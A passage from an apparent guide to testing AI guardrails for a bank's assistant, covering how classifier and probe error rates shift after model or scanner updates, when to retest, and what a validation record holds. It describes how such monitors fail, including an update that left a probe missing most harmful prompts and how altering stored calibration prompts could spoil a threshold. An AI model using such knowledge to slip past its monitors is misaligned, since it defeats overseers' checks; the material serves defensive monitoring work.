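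The definition of a false positive can also change when the classifier is updated. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the September update both as 60% fewer false positives and as about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from a new rule that allows the model to look for software vulnerabilities, a request that was correctly blocked under the old rule. Similarly, the bank could reduce its flags for investment advice by allowing fee comparisons, but the guard would be no better at telling advice from information.

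Anthropic also applied the 85% figure to all biology fallbacks across its products in August, but to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine in September. The two uses would be equivalent only if nearly all the fallbacks had come from such questions. A bank that reports its own progress should state what it counted, over what total, and whether the rule changed in between. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the updated safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5.

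### When the model changes and the threshold doesn't

A rail's error rates can change even if nobody modifies the rail. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (November 2026), Shire and Kim studied probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal state. They trained each probe on one version of a model, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied the same probe and threshold to the model's next version.

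The 18 main comparisons used 16 updates to public models. The largest rise in the false-positive rate was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any comparison. The table shows seven of the comparisons. The prompts differ between rows, so the detection rates are comparable only within a row.

| Update | False-positive rate afterwards, as a multiple of the old rate | Harmful prompts caught, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
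|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base model to instruction-following model | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| OLMo 2, base model to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71.0%, 89.8% | 0.973, 0.976 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, base models | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, instruction-following models | 2.3 | 77.3%, 83.9% | 0.981, 0.981 |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | 1.2 | 73.2%, 74.1% | 0.978, 0.977 |
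| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 1.0 | 74.3%, 69.7% | 0.979, 0.975 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

(The first multiple isn't exactly 15 because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the prompts.)

The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons, most of which went from a base model to an instruction-following one. The other nine were mostly updates to instruction-following models, and the rate doubled in two of them and fell by more than half in one. The second group is closer to what a deployed product would go through, but the groups also differed in how the models received the prompts, so the type of update may not explain the difference.

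AUROC hardly moved because an update tends to shift all the scores together. If the scores follow a bell curve, raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations would increase the share of harmless prompts over the threshold from 1% to 15% without changing the order of any two prompts. In about 90% of the 63 cases for which Shire and Kim preregistered predictions, changes in the average and spread of the harmless scores accounted for the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5.

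A team that tested only detection would have seen most of these updates as improvements, since detection rose wherever false positives at least doubled. The update in the last row is more dangerous. After it, the probe missed almost two thirds of harmful prompts, but complaints would have fallen because it also flagged far fewer harmless ones.

Correcting the threshold takes little work and no new labels. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. In all nine comparisons in the first group, this brought the average rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. But it doesn't guarantee the old detection rate. For the Mistral update with the largest rise, detection was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% at the new threshold, so the team has to measure detection again. Anyone who can alter the stored prompts can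 also spoil the new threshold, so the bank should restrict and log changes to them.

Resetting the threshold on unlabelled live traffic is riskier. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5%, one such method raised the threshold so much that detection fell to between 21% and 32%.

Stored prompts can also show whether the threshold needs to be reset. One check counts how many stored harmless prompts score above the old threshold. Across many layers of the first group's models, it identified 94% of the cases where the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89% of the rest. A check based on AUROC found only 2% of the cases with such a change. The bank should also run its hard-benign examples through the new model. After the Phi-3 update, the ordinary false-positive rate rose by only about a sixth, but the probe flagged safe prompts that sound dangerous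 2.2 times as often.

These results apply to rails that read a model's internals, because updating the model changes the numbers they read. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 has a live probe of this kind that checks every request and passes anything it flags to a second model. Shire and Kim tested small models and make no claims about deployed products.

A scanner that reads only text, such as Prompt Guard, gives a customer's message the same score whichever model answers it. Its scores change when the vendor retrains it, changes how it splits text or revises the formula for the score, as Protect AI did with LLM Guard. A rail that uses a general-purpose model as a judge can change whenever the provider updates that model. A new assistant model may also write longer replies or call different tools, which changes the text that scanners on replies and tool outputs receive.

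### What should trigger a retest

| Trigger | What may change | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New model behind the assistant | A probe's scores; the style of replies; the choice of tools | Stored prompts for probes; fresh drafts and tool outputs for text scanners |
| New scanner version or setting | Every score | Both error rates, with a new threshold if necessary |
| New feature, such as moving money | The harm from a miss; the kinds of text that reach the model | The threat model first, then the rail on the new text |
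| New market or language | How harmless messages and attacks score | Both error rates for the new group |
| New attack | The miss rate | The attack and variants of it, then false positives after any fix |
| End of the vendor's support | Nothing in the scanner, while attacks and traffic move on | Both error rates on a fixed schedule until the bank replaces it |

The last trigger already applies to LLM Guard. Cankurt notes in *LLM Guard* that Protect AI has archived the toolkit and no longer maintains it or its models. Version 0.3.16, which changed the risk score, was the last release. The package can still be installed as usual, so a team may not notice that maintenance has ended. Cankurt recommends a maintained alternative for new projects, but considers the toolkit usable for teams that already run it and need time to move.

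Some changes are unannounced. The tester who tried the MMLU questions on Fable 5 warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier on its own servers without changing the model. The bank can check for such changes by scoring a fixed set of stored texts every week. If the scores change, the scanner has changed. If they stay the same but the rail flags more live messages, the traffic has probably changed, perhaps because of an outage, a new product or a wave of attacks. Reviewers then have to read the flagged messages to find the cause.

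The flag rate can stay steady even when the rail's errors increase, because a fall in detected attacks can offset a rise in false alarms, and the rail may not flag new attacks. The bank should therefore label a new random sample of traffic every few months, even when nothing has triggered a retest.

### The validation record

A retest is useful only if the developers can compare it with the previous test. The record for the bank's injection scanner might look like this (the results here are invented).

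| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose and owner | Refuse typed jailbreaks and prompt injections; head of digital banking |
| Versions | Scanner 2.3, assistant model and its instructions, rail library, date of each |
| Settings | Threshold 0.97; refuse; if the scanner is down, answer without account access |
| Limits | 0.1% false positives, 20% misses |
| Calibration set | 10,000 harmless messages from September 1 to 14, with a checksum of the file |
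| False positives | 8 of 17,000 messages from October; under 0.09% with 95% confidence |
| Misses | 52 of 400 attacks, or 13%; interval 10% to 17% |
| Groups and difficult texts | Both error rates by language; hard-benign results listed separately |
| Labelling | Version of the written policy, agreement between annotators, disputed cases |
| Live trial | Dates of each stage, refusals reviewed, appeals, any return to shadow mode |
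| Known gaps | Too few attacks in Hindi to measure the miss rate |
| Next test | March 1, or earlier after any trigger |

The record should give counts as well as percentages. It should also list the thresholds the developers tried and rejected, so the next team doesn't repeat the work or mistake an old compromise for an oversight.

The bank should keep each record after a newer one replaces it. Anthropic's changelog for the Fable 5 system card gives the date of the switch from hidden to visible safeguards and lists the revised sections, but most of the original description is gone from the current edition. If a customer disputes a refusal from last spring, the bank will need to know which scanner version, threshold and written policy applied that day.
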